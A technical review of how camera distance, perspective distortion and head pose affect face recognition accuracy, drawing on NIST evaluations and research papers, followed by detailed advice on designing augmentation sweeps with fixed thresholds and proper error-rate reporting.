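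Comparing the network's shape parameters by their cosine worked better. The chance that a genuine pair scored higher than an impostor pair was 0.866, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shapes fitted to landmarks alone reached 0.892 when the researchers supplied the true camera distance and 0.690 when they did not. The network had therefore learned some tolerance of distance, but less than one would hope for on such easy photographs. However, it was designed to estimate shape, and an embedding model trained only to separate identities may rely on shape much less.

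Damer, Wainakh and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning-based face recognition and the robustness to perspective distortion*, tested verification itself, using a database collected for the purpose. Perspective distortion affected their deep model's verification performance if training had not taken it into account. Training on the same number of images, but with more varied perspectives, reduced the effect. This fits Bas and Smith's explanation that training sets gathered from the web consist mainly of celebrity photographs and usually contain no images from selfie distance. It is unclear whether this is still true of the largest current training sets.

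No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to report the FNMR at a fixed threshold for the same people photographed at several distances, so the size of the effect on current networks appears to be unmeasured. The Caltech photographs could give only a rough first estimate, because they include just 53 people who can be compared between the nearest and farthest positions. By the rule of three, even a model that rejected none of those 53 pairs could have a true FNMR of almost 6%.

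Comparing ordinary selfies with identity photographs would not isolate the effect of distance, because the two also differ in lighting, expression and pitch. Camera height changes pitch more at short range. A phone held 10 cm above eye level points down at the face by 18 degrees from 30 cm away, but by only 4 degrees from 150 cm.

### Correcting the photograph

Software can try to make a close photograph look as if it had been taken from farther away, but it needs to know the original distance. That distance is hard to infer from landmarks alone, because a narrow face far away and a broader face close up can produce almost the same landmarks. Bas and Smith generated landmarks from faces at 30 cm and fitted a 3D face model on the wrong assumption that the distance was 120 cm. The landmarks still matched to within 0.26% of the distance between the eyes, but the fitted surface was off by an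 average of 13 mm, compared with 7 mm when the correct distance was used.

Valente and Soatto proposed a correction that moves 64 landmarks by an amount learned from the 33 people outside their test, and stretches the rest of the picture to fit. It raised success rates at 13 cm, where the distortion was worst, but made no consistent difference at longer distances.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perspective Undistortion of Portraits*, corrected close-up portraits with a chain of neural networks. The first estimates the camera distance, the second predicts how far to move each pixel, and the third fills in parts hidden from the close camera, such as the ears. They tested the correction on face verification with OpenFace, an open-source face recognition system, using about 14,000 pairs of computer-rendered faces, half of which showed the same person twice. Each pair had one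 close-up and one view from 1.6 metres. Correcting the close-up raised the accuracy from 91.37% to 94.73%, removing about two fifths of the errors.

That is the best evidence that correction can help recognition, but it doesn't include the accuracy for pairs in which both faces are rendered from 1.6 metres, so nobody can tell how many of the original errors came from distance. The correction networks had also trained on renderings from the same collection of 3D faces, although of different people, and real selfies may be harder. Accuracy on equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs is also a poor guide to false matches at a strict threshold. False matches are a concern when a network generates a missing ear, because it can base that ear only on other people's ears.

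Correction may also help before the embedding stage. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, the landmark detector OpenPose failed on 9.0% of the close-up renderings and on none of the corrected ones.

*DisCO* uses a generative network to search for a 3D face and a camera position that together reproduce a photograph, then renders that face from farther away. The search takes about 130 seconds per face. For 43 people from the Caltech collection, the method turned photographs taken at 60 cm into views from 480 cm. This reduced the landmark error against real 480 cm photographs from 0.227 to 0.138.

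Wang and colleagues mainly tested how the corrected photographs looked. They did compute the ArcFace cosine between corrected and real distant photographs, which averaged 0.859, but they reported neither verification error rates nor the cosine for uncorrected photographs. The highest cosine in their comparison, 0.893, came from an older method that changes the picture only slightly. This suggests that uncorrected photographs might have scored about as well, and that ArcFace can handle a distance of 60 cm when the camera and lighting stay the same. It doesn't show how ArcFace performs at 25 cm. For now, an operator who wants to add a correction step should measure both error rates with and without it, because a more natural-looking face doesn't necessarily produce a better embedding.

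### How far away to put the camera

The simplest remedy is to take the photograph from farther away. *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) reports that, under the international standard ISO/IEC 39794-5, the eyes should be 0.7 to 4 metres from the camera for one-to-one comparison and 1 to 4 metres for gallery searches. The selfie range of 20 to 60 cm is too close for either.

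Kabbani and colleagues report that the standard also limits magnification distortion to 7%. This limit cannot apply to the full depth from nose to ears, because at the permitted 70 cm the nose in the example above is magnified by 19% relative to the ears. It is magnified by 4.5% relative to the eyes.

The upper limit exists because the face covers fewer pixels as the camera moves away. By the pinhole formula, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels puts eyes that are 6.3 cm apart 90 pixels apart at 70 cm, 42 at 150 cm and 16 at 4 metres. Beyond about 175 cm, alignment software has to enlarge this face to get the eyes 36 pixels apart, and enlarging adds no detail. A lens with three times the focal length would put the eyes 47 pixels apart at 4 metres. Zooming in can therefore restore the detail in a distant photograph, although it can't correct the proportions of a close one. Where there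 is room, the best arrangement is to move the camera back and zoom in.

Recording the camera distance at capture helps. The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Extensible biometric data interchange formats* (2019) includes a field for it, and some cameras store it in the image file, but a scanned paper photograph has no record of it. Merkle and colleagues describe how to estimate the distance from the number of pixels between the eyes, assuming that real eyes are 60 to 65 mm apart. The estimate requires a known focal length and an uncropped image at its original size. It also assumes a frontal face. At 60 degrees of yaw the eyes appear half as far apart, so the estimated distance is about twice the true one.

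## How large the losses are on real photographs

On current evidence, the best few commercial algorithms lose little accuracy when one of two good photographs shows a head turned by 45 degrees or more. A typical algorithm rejects about five times as many genuine pairs in that situation as it does with ordinary border photographs. In full profile, even very good algorithms miss many people. Published scores often look better than this because the most popular tests are easier than the task a border gate performs.

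### Test sets with turned heads

Multi-PIE, a studio collection from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the cleanest results by angle. It contains photographs of 337 people taken by 15 cameras. Thirteen stood at head height, 15 degrees apart, and covered the half-circle from one profile to the other. The cameras fired almost simultaneously, so a person's expression hardly differs between views.

In 2017, Rui Huang and colleagues used Multi-PIE to test Light CNN, a compact face recognition network. They gave it one frontal photograph of each of 137 people and measured how often it matched a turned view to the right person. Its accuracy fell only slightly from about 97% at 30 degrees to 92% at 45, but then dropped to 62% at 60, 24% at 75 and less than 6% at 90. Results at full profile have improved a great deal since then. Mesec and Jović's network reached 70% even without synthetic profiles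 in its training. But picking one of 137 people in a well-lit studio is much easier than verification at a strict threshold.

Celebrities in Frontal-Profile (CFP), a dataset that Sengupta and colleagues released in 2016, has ten frontal and four profile photographs from the web of each of 500 people. One test pairs frontal photographs with each other, and another, usually called CFP-FP, pairs frontal photographs with profiles. Each test has 3,500 genuine and 3,500 impostor pairs. People judged 96.24% of the frontal pairs and 94.57% of the frontal-profile pairs correctly. The best network at the time scored 96.40% on frontal pairs, about the same as people, but only 84.91% on frontal-profile pairs.

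That gap had closed by 2022, with AdaFace reaching about 99.2% on CFP-FP, well above the human score. The human score may also be too high, since some judges could have recognised the celebrities. CFP has only two kinds of view, so it can't show at what angle a model begins to fail.

CPLFW (2018) re-pairs the people in LFW so that the two photographs in a genuine pair differ in pose. Its impostor pairs match in sex and race, which removes some easy clues. The AdaFace model that reached 99.2% on CFP-FP scored about 94.6% on CPLFW. The more similar impostor pairs also lower the score, so the difference is not an effect of pose alone.

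IJB-C, also from 2018, has a "covariate" protocol that labels single photographs with properties such as yaw, roll, age and occlusion. Testers can group pairs of photographs by their difference in yaw and compute the error rates for each group. The protocol has tens of millions of impostor pairs, enough to measure low false match rates. Lu and colleagues used it in the study that found an unexpectedly large effect of roll. However, people who pose for a camera usually look into it, so profile photographs are more often candid shots with blur or poor light. Testers can therefore use IJB-C to find which photographs fail, but not to measure how much of the failure the angle caused. Multi-PIE does isolate the angle, but all its photographs were taken in a studio.

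### What 99% accuracy leaves out

Testers usually score CFP-FP and CPLFW by choosing the threshold that gives the fewest errors on nine tenths of the pairs, applying it to the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. Both sets have equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, so a false match counts as much as a false non-match. An operator who tolerates only one false match in a million sets a far higher threshold.

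An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that impostor scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and that the scores of genuine frontal-profile pairs follow one with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A threshold of 0.15 is 2.5 standard deviations from both means. The system then gets 0.6% of each kind of pair wrong, for an accuracy of 99.4%. If the operator instead sets the threshold by a permitted false match rate, the same scores give these results:

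| Permitted false match rate (illustrative) | Threshold | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.22 | 5.6% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.29 | 21% |

A model with 99.4% accuracy could thus reject a fifth of genuine pairs at a border gate. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes, so this table isn't reliable for converting one measure into another. CFP-FP can't supply the missing figure either, because it has only 3,500 impostor pairs. By the rule of three, even a model that makes no false matches on them could have an actual false match rate (FMR) of almost 0.09%.

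Tuning the threshold on CFP-FP also tends to understate the loss in a working system, because every genuine pair in that test contains a profile. A working system has one threshold for everybody, normally chosen on frontal faces. Turned heads lower genuine scores, so the threshold that works best on CFP-FP will tend to be lower than the operator's.

Scores near the top of the scale are also too close to distinguish between models. On 7,000 pairs, a lead of 0.1 percentage points means seven pairs, and the standard error of a 99.2% score is about as large. Some of the remaining errors may also be wrong labels. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), who works for ROC, a company that sells face recognition, raises the same problem for NIST's mugshot test. He asks whether the last errors come from identical twins, poor images or mistakes in the records, and suggests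 measuring at FMRs of one in ten million or one in a hundred million. That would require far more impostor comparisons.

### Portraits turned by 45 degrees

NIST's ongoing one-to-one evaluation gives the most useful figures for an operator, because it tests commercial algorithms at a fixed, strict FMR. Its "visa-border" comparison pairs a good visa photograph with a webcam picture from a border crossing. In February 2023, NIST added a version with a yaw of 45 degrees or more.

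Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the results as they stood on 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and has an algorithm in the test. NIST's table lists one algorithm per developer, 451 in all, although not every developer has a result in every column. The figures are false non-match rates (FNMR):

| Comparison | FMR | Best competitor | Neurotechnology | Median |
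|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa-border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.78% |
| Visa-border, yaw of 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 0.96% | 3.85% |
| Border-border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 0.35% | 4.70% |
| Mugshot-mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Border-kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 3.78% | 13.17% |

Of 10,000 genuine pairs with a turned head, the best algorithm would reject 24, and the median algorithm among developers with a result would reject 385. The best and median algorithms may differ from row to row, so only the Neurotechnology column is sure to follow a single algorithm. That algorithm's FNMR is five times as high with the turned heads.

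A low error rate on ordinary border photographs does not guarantee a low one on turned heads. Paravision's *Company delivers #1 global ranking in challenging image category* (2023) gives results for an algorithm that had the same false non-match rate (FNMR) as Neurotechnology's on the visa-border comparison, 0.19%. With turned heads, it wrongly rejected 0.25% of genuine pairs, while Neurotechnology's rejected 0.96%.

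(The trade press printed Paravision's result wrongly. Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST's new high-angle dataset* (2023) gives it as "0.0025 percent", but Paravision's table lists 0.0025 as a fraction, which is 0.25%. If the printed figure were right, the algorithm would have found turned heads 76 times easier than ordinary border photographs.)

In the border-border row, both photographs come from border webcams, with some variation in pose, poor light and partly cropped faces. The best and median figures are both slightly worse than with turned heads. For these algorithms, replacing the good portrait with a second webcam picture seems to reduce accuracy about as much as turning the head 45 degrees.

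The quality of the turned photographs may be part of the reason. Paravision describes the category as good enrolment images compared with turned faces, but NIST's own description, as quoted by Biometric Update, is "non-frontal portrait to border comparisons". Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) also places the yaw in the visa images. If the portrait is the turned picture, the category tests turned heads in good photographs, and recognition will probably be less accurate than the table suggests when a camera captures a passer-by from the side.

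The kiosk row comes closest in the table to testing pitch. Kiosks photograph people without an attendant, and Neurotechnology notes that many of the faces point considerably downwards. Even the best algorithm rejects 3.34% of genuine pairs, although the permitted FMR is ten times as high as for the turned heads. But some of the pictures crop the face or include other people, so 3.34% is only an upper limit on the loss from pitch alone.

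### Progress since 2023

In March 2023, a month after NIST introduced the category, the best algorithm rejected 0.31% of pairs with a turned head, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification*. Paravision's algorithm reached 0.25% that June, and by October 2026 the best rate had fallen only to 0.24%. Neurotechnology's error rate on these pairs fell from 1.50% to 0.96%, and its rate on the ordinary visa-border set fell by a similar proportion, from 0.27% to 0.19%.

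The algorithms just behind the leader improved much more. Klare used NIST's table of April 2025 to compare the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. The newer group made less than a third as many errors on turned heads. Errors fell about 1.5-fold on visa-border pictures and 1.3-fold on kiosk pictures, while mugshot accuracy barely changed. This fits Paravision's remark in 2023 that accuracy dropped steeply after the top five algorithms. Since then, more developers have caught up with the leaders.

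The median may make the typical current product look worse than it is, because the table Klare used still included algorithms more than three years old. But an operator may still be running one of those. In his slides *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), NIST's Patrick Grother warns about using old algorithms and recommends regular upgrades. A vendor's current rank is weak evidence of how well a version installed in 2021 performs.

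### False matches at large angles

Turning the head may also make strangers look more alike to an algorithm. In NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) plotted both FNMR and FMR against yaw. Grother's slides from 2026 report that both rise as yaw increases. He presents this as anomalous behaviour, alongside an example in which a very low-resolution image produces a high score when compared with a stranger.

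Turned heads therefore raise the risk of both kinds of error. If the FMR rises with yaw at a fixed threshold, an evaluator has to raise the threshold to keep the FMR at one in a million among turned faces. NIST appears to do this, since Neurotechnology says that both the genuine and the impostor pairs in this category have large differences in yaw. An operator who keeps a threshold chosen on frontal faces would then reject fewer turned travellers and accept more impostors than NIST's table suggests.

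Grother also says face recognition is expected to work within a "capture envelope" of 5 degrees of yaw or pitch either way and 8 degrees of roll. Many algorithms do well far outside it, so it is better read as a target for whoever installs the camera than as the point at which recognition fails.

### Searching with a full profile

NIST's one-to-many evaluation reports results for profiles separately, unlike the 45-degree category. It uses profile photographs taken at 90 degrees to search a gallery of frontal mugshots. A search misses when the right person is in the gallery but the algorithm does not return them. NIST's miss rate depends on the number of people enrolled, the number of candidates the operator examines, and the score threshold. With a threshold of zero, the algorithm returns its best candidates however low their scores, and a person reviews them.

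Paravision (2025) reports the results for two generations of its software:

| Search | Gen 6 misses | Gen 7 misses |
|---|---|---|
| Border photograph against visa photographs | 0.26% | 0.22% |
| 90° profile against frontal mugshots | 43.11% | 14.39% |

Gen 6, which led the 45-degree category in 2023 with an FNMR of 0.25%, missed more than two fifths of the people in full profile. The first figure measures verification and the second measures search, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large to ignore. Gen 7 cut the misses by two thirds but still missed about one person in seven in profile, 65 times its rate for border photographs.

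Klare's result for the same kind of search seems better, with several algorithms ranking the right person first about 95% of the time in a database of 1.6 million. But the right person can rank first with a low score. If Paravision's results include a score threshold, which the company does not state, such a search could count as a miss. Rank alone is useful to a police investigator who reviews every candidate. A verification system must answer yes or no from a score, so results that include a threshold are closer to what it does.

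Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with later photographs of himself. A 2014 photograph with 90 degrees of yaw returned him in first place with a high score, as did one with 55 degrees of pitch. ICAO (2023), a set of slides from the UN's civil aviation agency, already showed these examples, so the ability isn't new. The examples show that full-profile recognition is possible for one man's face, but Paravision's miss rates are a better guide to how often it works.

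Mugshots are also a favourable case, since the police control the camera and the lighting. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports results for people who make no effort to face the camera. In a collection of television footage, with a gallery of only 935 people, the best algorithm in 2015 missed 62% of the people and the best in 2024 missed 20%. At a boarding gate, with a gallery of 48,000, the best miss rate fell from 9% to a figure that rounds to zero. Hom and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the television footage to frequent large yaw angles and to uncontrolled enrolment pictures, so pose accounts for only part of the remaining 20%.

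### When the ranking changes

Turning the head affects some models much more than others, so the best model for frontal faces may not be the best for turned ones. In NIST's results of March 2026, an algorithm from ROC ranked fourth on mugshots and fourteenth on turned heads, according to Biometric Update. This is limited evidence because ranks don't show the size of the gaps, and on mugshots the best and median algorithms are only about a quarter of a percentage point apart. Other algorithms barely change rank, such as Entrust's, which ranked 178th on the visa-border set in January 2026 and 181st with turned heads.

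Abaare, Ianetta and colleagues (2026), in *VTF900*, found a clearer reversal, although on a different and much harder task. They compared thermal images, which mostly record the heat that a face gives off, with ordinary photographs. Such a system could recognise people in the dark. They collected images of 900 people, who turned their heads towards marked points up to about 60 degrees to either side. For the main comparison, they enrolled ten frontal photographs of each of 888 people and tested frontal and turned thermal images against them. These are the FNMRs of four of the seven models at an FMR of 1%:

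| Model | Frontal thermal images | Turned thermal images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 50.2% | 74.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 51.0% | 72.7% |
| DPIT-ResNet50 | 53.0% | 68.1% |
| Swin-S | 62.6% | 73.4% |

ViT-B falls from first place to fourth, and DPIT-ResNet50 rises from third to first. Abaare and colleagues attribute this to the design of the networks. They believe the transformers (ViT-B, DINOv2-B and Swin-S) rely more on the overall structure of the face, whereas DPIT-ResNet50 relies on local features that change less when the face turns. But the developers of DPIT also trained it specifically to tolerate changes of pose, and the transformers had no such training, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

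These error rates don't show how well face recognition works with ordinary cameras. Every model here rejects at least half of the genuine pairs, even at an FMR 10,000 times as high as the one in NIST's border tests. The transformers also learned the thermal task from only 236 people. But a ranking on frontal faces can mislead with ordinary cameras too, so a tester who expects turned heads should compare candidate models on turned heads.

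Abaare and colleagues also repeated the test with enrolment photographs from many angles. At the same FMR, the FNMR for turned faces fell from 68.1% to 63.9% for DPIT-ResNet50 and from 74.7% to 71.0% for ViT-B. The new enrolment used about 115 photographs per person instead of ten and averaged their embeddings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra angles.

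## Designing an augmentation sweep

Most results on real photographs mix the effect of pose with those of blur, lighting and other differences. An augmentation sweep separates these effects by changing one factor at a time, although it tests only an imitation of real blur or poor light.

The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how people respond to stimuli of controlled strength. A psychologist might show people increasingly blurred faces and plot the share of correct answers against the amount of blur, producing a response curve. *Fair SA* (2022), which uses similar curves to study fairness, describes two earlier studies that altered face images step by step. Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018) developed the idea into a full test procedure in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, and it is still a good one to follow.

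### The 2018 procedure

Richard Webster and colleagues first removed the people whom an algorithm already got wrong, so that those errors would not be mistaken for effects of the change. Their program compares all the starting images at a given threshold and treats each error as a link between the people involved. It removes the person with the most links, then the next, until no errors remain. It runs a 250-trial search for the threshold that removes the fewest people, slightly favoring high thresholds because they produce fewer false matches. The researchers call this step "herding" and the remaining people "sheep", following an older scheme that names types of users after farm animals.

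They then altered images from LFW with blur, occlusion, four kinds of noise, and changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness. Each alteration had 200 levels, spaced more closely near the original image. At each level they recorded the match rate, the share of altered images that still matched the right person at the fixed threshold. The experiment used about 5.5 million images and 13.7 billion comparisons.

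The five algorithms are now outdated. VGG-Face, a deep network, withstood the changes best. OpenBR, which uses hand-designed features, did better than several of the deep networks in most experiments, although it usually scores lower than they do on ordinary test sets. In a smaller experiment with computer-rendered heads, just closing the eyes reduced the match rate of three algorithms sharply and hardly affected the other two.

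FaceNet and OpenFace are two programs whose developers both reported implementing the same Google design. FaceNet was more accurate on LFW (0.992 against 0.929), but it failed earlier under most of the changes. To find out why, Richard Webster and colleagues examined the code and data. They found that the programs differed in network architecture, in the software that locates and aligns faces, and in training images. FaceNet's developers had filtered out difficult training images, such as partly covered faces. The researchers consider this filtering the most likely cause, but they did not retrain either network to check.

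The procedure needs some changes before it suits verification. Four of the five algorithms kept all 1,000 starting images, including OpenFace, which gets about 7% of ordinary LFW pairs wrong, so the starting comparison was probably much easier than verification. The published pseudocode appears to compare each altered image with the same set of images before alteration. If so, the curves measure how much an image can change and still match its own original. Two different photographs of a person start with a lower score, so a smaller drop can make the match fail. Each algorithm also had its own threshold, with no common false match rate (FMR), so some of the gap between two curves may be due to one threshold being stricter. The curves show only correct matches, so a change that made strangers look alike could go unnoticed.

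### Freezing the system and its threshold

Before changing any image, the tester should choose the model, face detector, alignment method, crop size and image-reading software, and keep them the same throughout the sweep. If any of them is updated partway through, the effect of the update could be mistaken for the effect of the image change being tested. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026) recorded a digital fingerprint of their frozen gesture model, which makes a later swap easy to detect.

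The next step is to choose the threshold on unchanged images of people who do not appear in the sweep. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), a paper on removing identity information from image embeddings, does this for an FMR of one in 10,000, then holds the threshold fixed in every test and reports how many false matches occur. But it allows as few as 10,000 impostor pairs, which is too few. Only one of them should match at the target rate, so a single pair largely decides where the threshold lies. A million impostor pairs would give about 100 false matches.

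In the drone experiment, the effect of a change in threshold can easily be mistaken for an effect of the images. The drone obeys hand gestures only while it recognises its operator's face. At a threshold of 0.18, the system rejected 0.32% of genuine comparisons on still images and 7.3% of frames from the drone in flight. For actual use, Salih and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.55, because a false match would give a stranger control of the drone. This raised the rejection rate in flight to 35.1%, and a rule that tolerates brief dips in the score reduced it to 19.3%. The paper's abstract contrasts 0.32% with 19.3%, but these figures come from different images, thresholds and decision rules. Only the rise from 0.32% to 7.3% keeps the threshold fixed, and it may also have a second cause, because the system skipped the five-point alignment used in the network's training. The flight figures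 also come from a single operator.

### Why the threshold must stay fixed

Many changes lower the scores of both genuine and impostor pairs. If a tester resets the threshold at every level, the threshold falls with the scores, and the test accepts many pairs that a working system with a fixed threshold would reject.

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. They searched a gallery of 12,926 people, with two mugshots of each, and used a threshold to decide whether the person in the search image was enrolled. In one version of the test they kept the threshold that suited sharp images, and in another they reset it at each level of image quality so that the system made the two kinds of error about equally often.

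| Search image | Enrolled people accepted, threshold fixed at 0.495 | Strangers accepted, fixed | Reset threshold | Enrolled people accepted, reset | Strangers accepted, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.495 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Blur, width 4 | 33.0% | 0% | 0.368 | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| Reduced to 18 × 18 pixels | 33.0% | 0% | 0.373 | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 0.9% | 0% | 0.322 | 64.4% | 34.9% |

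With the blur, the system in its normal setting missed two thirds of the enrolled people. After a reset it missed fewer than one in ten, but it accepted 9% of strangers, 45 times as many as before. Reporting only the 91.1% would hide both problems. This test was a search, not a verification, but verification with a fixed threshold can be affected in the same way.

Resetting the threshold to keep the FMR constant is less misleading, since strangers are not falsely matched more often. But nobody can run such a system, because the operator would have to know how blurred the next photograph will be. Results with a reset threshold can show whether the altered images still contain enough information to separate people, but they belong in a separate, clearly labeled column.

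### Choosing pairs

For genuine pairs, the simplest design uses one pair per person, made up of two different photographs. The pairs are then close to independent, which makes the statistics easier. The photographs should resemble those the system will compare in use, such as a passport portrait and a gate-camera picture.

The sweep also needs impostor pairs, because a change may make strangers more alike. Pairing people at random produces many easy cases, such as a young woman with an old man. Pairs of the same sex and similar age are a harder test, but the tester should then choose the threshold using pairs of the same kind. Otherwise the FMR will be off target before any image changes.

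Some genuine pairs will fail to match even without any change. Richard Webster and colleagues dropped these pairs, which gives a cleaner measure of the change's effect because every remaining failure is new. But the pairs that remain are unusually easy, so their failure rate is a poor guide to what to expect at a gate. The tester can avoid the choice by keeping every pair, logging its result at level zero, and calculating the results with and without the pairs that failed there.

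Dropping pairs can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose model A rejects 12 of 1,000 unchanged pairs and model B rejects 80. If each model is then tested only on the pairs it accepted, B's test set has 68 fewer pairs than A's. The missing pairs are probably hard ones, so B may look more robust than it is. A fairer comparison uses the pairs that both models accept at level zero and also reports the results for all 1,000.

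### Choosing changes and levels

Every change needs a unit that another tester could reproduce. Rotation can be measured in degrees, and erasing by the share of the face it covers. Blur is harder to specify because its effect depends on the size of the face in pixels. A blur 4 pixels wide on a photograph with the eyes 180 pixels apart shrinks to 0.8 pixels in an aligned crop with the eyes 36 pixels apart. Stating the blur relative to the distance between the eyes is safer. Pangelinan and colleagues give this distance for their low-resolution images as about 6 pixels at 18 × 18 and 5 pixels at 14 × 14.

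Numbered severity levels are less informative. Kang and colleagues use five levels for each change and list the settings behind them, so others can repeat the test. For random occlusion, the levels rise in equal steps from 5% to 25% of the image. For colour saturation, the settings are 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5 and 20, so the first two reduce saturation and the other three increase it. The first level of colour shift allows a maximum of 0 degrees, so it changes nothing. The five levels of "accessories" are combinations of clear glasses, reflective glasses and a fringe. Averages over such levels can still rank models, but a response curve needs a horizontal axis along which the size of the change increases.

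A good way to choose levels is to start with a few, each double the last, such as blur widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels. If the error rate is acceptable at 2 and much too high at 4, the tester adds levels between them. This takes far fewer images than testing 200 levels of every change. It could miss a failure confined to a narrow band between two coarse levels, so a dense, evenly spaced grid is better when computing time is plentiful.

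The range should extend beyond what the cameras will produce, so that the curve shows how much margin remains before recognition fails. It should also start at zero strength, with the image still passing through all the same software, including any resizing and saving. If the scores at zero differ from those of the untouched files, the software is altering the images in some unintended way.

### Where to apply the change

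Changing the whole photograph before face detection tests the whole system, while changing the aligned crop tests only the embedding model. The difference matters most for rotation within the image plane. A photograph rotated by 20 degrees is almost upright when it reaches the embedding model if the aligner works, but a crop rotated after alignment keeps the full 20 degrees.

A third option helps locate the cause of a failure. The tester changes the whole photograph but aligns it using the landmarks from the original, transformed in the same way as the image if the change is geometric. If a pair fails with newly detected landmarks but passes with the original ones, the landmark locator is at fault. Developers deciding what to repair should run this test, but operators who only want to know whether the system works can skip it.

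The tester must also decide whether to alter one image of the pair or both. A test for a passport gate should alter only the live picture, because the portrait on file stays the same. Altering both suits a comparison of two surveillance images from similar cameras, but it can hide a loss of accuracy, because an identical change may push both embeddings in the same direction and keep their score high. Impostor scores can rise for the same reason. When both images receive noise or random occlusion, each should get its own random pattern, since a shared pattern would make the images similar in a way unrelated to the faces.

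### What to record

For every pair and level, the log should contain the score, the decision, and whether the detector found a face in each image. A failed detection should have its own code. If the software stores it as a score of zero, nobody can later distinguish it from a real zero, and the average score will be wrong.

Saving the detected rectangle and the landmarks also helps. Under heavy noise, a detector may return a rectangle around a patch of background, which produces a meaningless embedding. Comparing the rectangle with the one from the unchanged image reveals the error without manual labeling.

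With a complete log, the tester can try another threshold or leave out some pairs without running the models again. Salih and colleagues wrote a script that recalculates every number in their paper from the logs and flags any it cannot reproduce. This check takes little effort and guards against errors in a test with thousands of files.

### Error rates and response curves

The tester calculates the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the false match rate (FMR) at each level, always with the same threshold. A pair in which a face goes undetected counts as rejected, because the user experiences a rejection. To judge the embedding model alone, the tester leaves those pairs out.

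The flip rate is the share of the $N$ genuine pairs whose decision $d_i$ at level $\ell$ differs from the one at level zero:

$$\mathrm{Flip}(\ell)=\frac{\#\{i:d_i(\ell)\neq d_i(0)\}}{N}$$

The count of flips includes pairs that go from "different people" to "same person", so it can be larger than the change in FNMR. Whether a pair flips also depends on its starting score. With a threshold of 0.30, a pair at 0.31 flips after a loss of 0.02, while a pair at 0.62 can lose 0.30 and still match. A plot of the score losses in the log should therefore accompany the count of flips.

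Kang and colleagues instead use the relative loss of accuracy, where $A$ is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{relative loss}(\ell)=\frac{A(0)-A(\ell)}{A(0)}$$

This measure makes large failures look moderate. Half of the pairs in LFW are genuine, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, one ShuffleNet model fell from 99.43% to 59.54%, a relative loss of 40%. But the model had started only 49.43 points above guessing and lost 39.89 of them, or 81%.

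The response curve plots one of these rates against the level. It often has an S shape, flat at first, then steep, then flat again near total failure. Nakamura (2025), in *Transformation Tolerance of Facial Recognition Technology and Informative Evaluation Metrics*, fitted S-shaped curves to the performance of five recent models under increasing blur. A common formula for the share of pairs that still match is

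$$p(\ell)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\ell-\ell_{50})/w}}$$

where $\ell_{50}$ is the level at which half the pairs fail, and $w$ sets how gradual the drop is. The midpoint is a convenient summary, but operators care more about where the first few per cent fail. Take two models that both have a midpoint of 4. If $w$ is 0.5 for one and 1 for the other, they reject 1.8% and 11.9% of genuine pairs at level 2.

Each pair also has a first failing level, the lowest tested level at which the system rejects it. Sorting pairs by this level shows which faces are fragile, and looking at those photographs often suggests why. Some pairs fail at one level and pass at a higher one, because the noise differs or the detected position of a landmark jumps. The tester should count these pairs, because if there are many, a binary search between a passing and a failing level will give unreliable answers.

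### Combining changes

Changes that are harmless alone may cause failures together. Suppose mild blur alone raises the FNMR from 1% to 3%, and a small rotation alone raises it from 1% to 4%. If the effects added up, the two together would give 6%. A measured 18% would mean that each change makes the other's effect worse.

Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Five changes at ten levels each give 100,000 combinations. With 1,000 genuine pairs, that means 100 million altered images, about 18 times as many as Richard Webster and colleagues produced.

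One alternative is to cross two changes at a time and leave the other three at zero. Five changes form ten pairs, each with 100 combinations of levels, so this takes about 1,000 settings. Each pair gives a 10-by-10 map of error rates, which is easy to read. Nakamura crossed blur with colour variation and found that blur significantly affected every model and colour variation affected none. With those models, a tester short of time could reasonably leave colour out of further combinations.

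A pairwise design needs fewer settings. It varies all five changes at once and chooses the settings so that every pair of levels from two different changes occurs at least once. There are 1,000 such pairs and each setting covers ten of them, so the minimum is 100 settings, though software usually needs somewhat more. If the levels run up to total failure, most settings will include at least one change that causes failure on its own, and the results will provide little information about combinations. The design works better with levels that each passed when tested alone. It can also miss a failure that requires three particular changes.

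A random design picks the level of each change at random. If 1% of settings cause a failure, 300 random settings have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A statistical model fitted to the results can estimate the effect of each change and of the main combinations. Random settings are good for finding failures nobody thought to look for, but they seldom land on the boundary where recognition starts to fail, so an interesting result needs a small, evenly spaced sweep around it.

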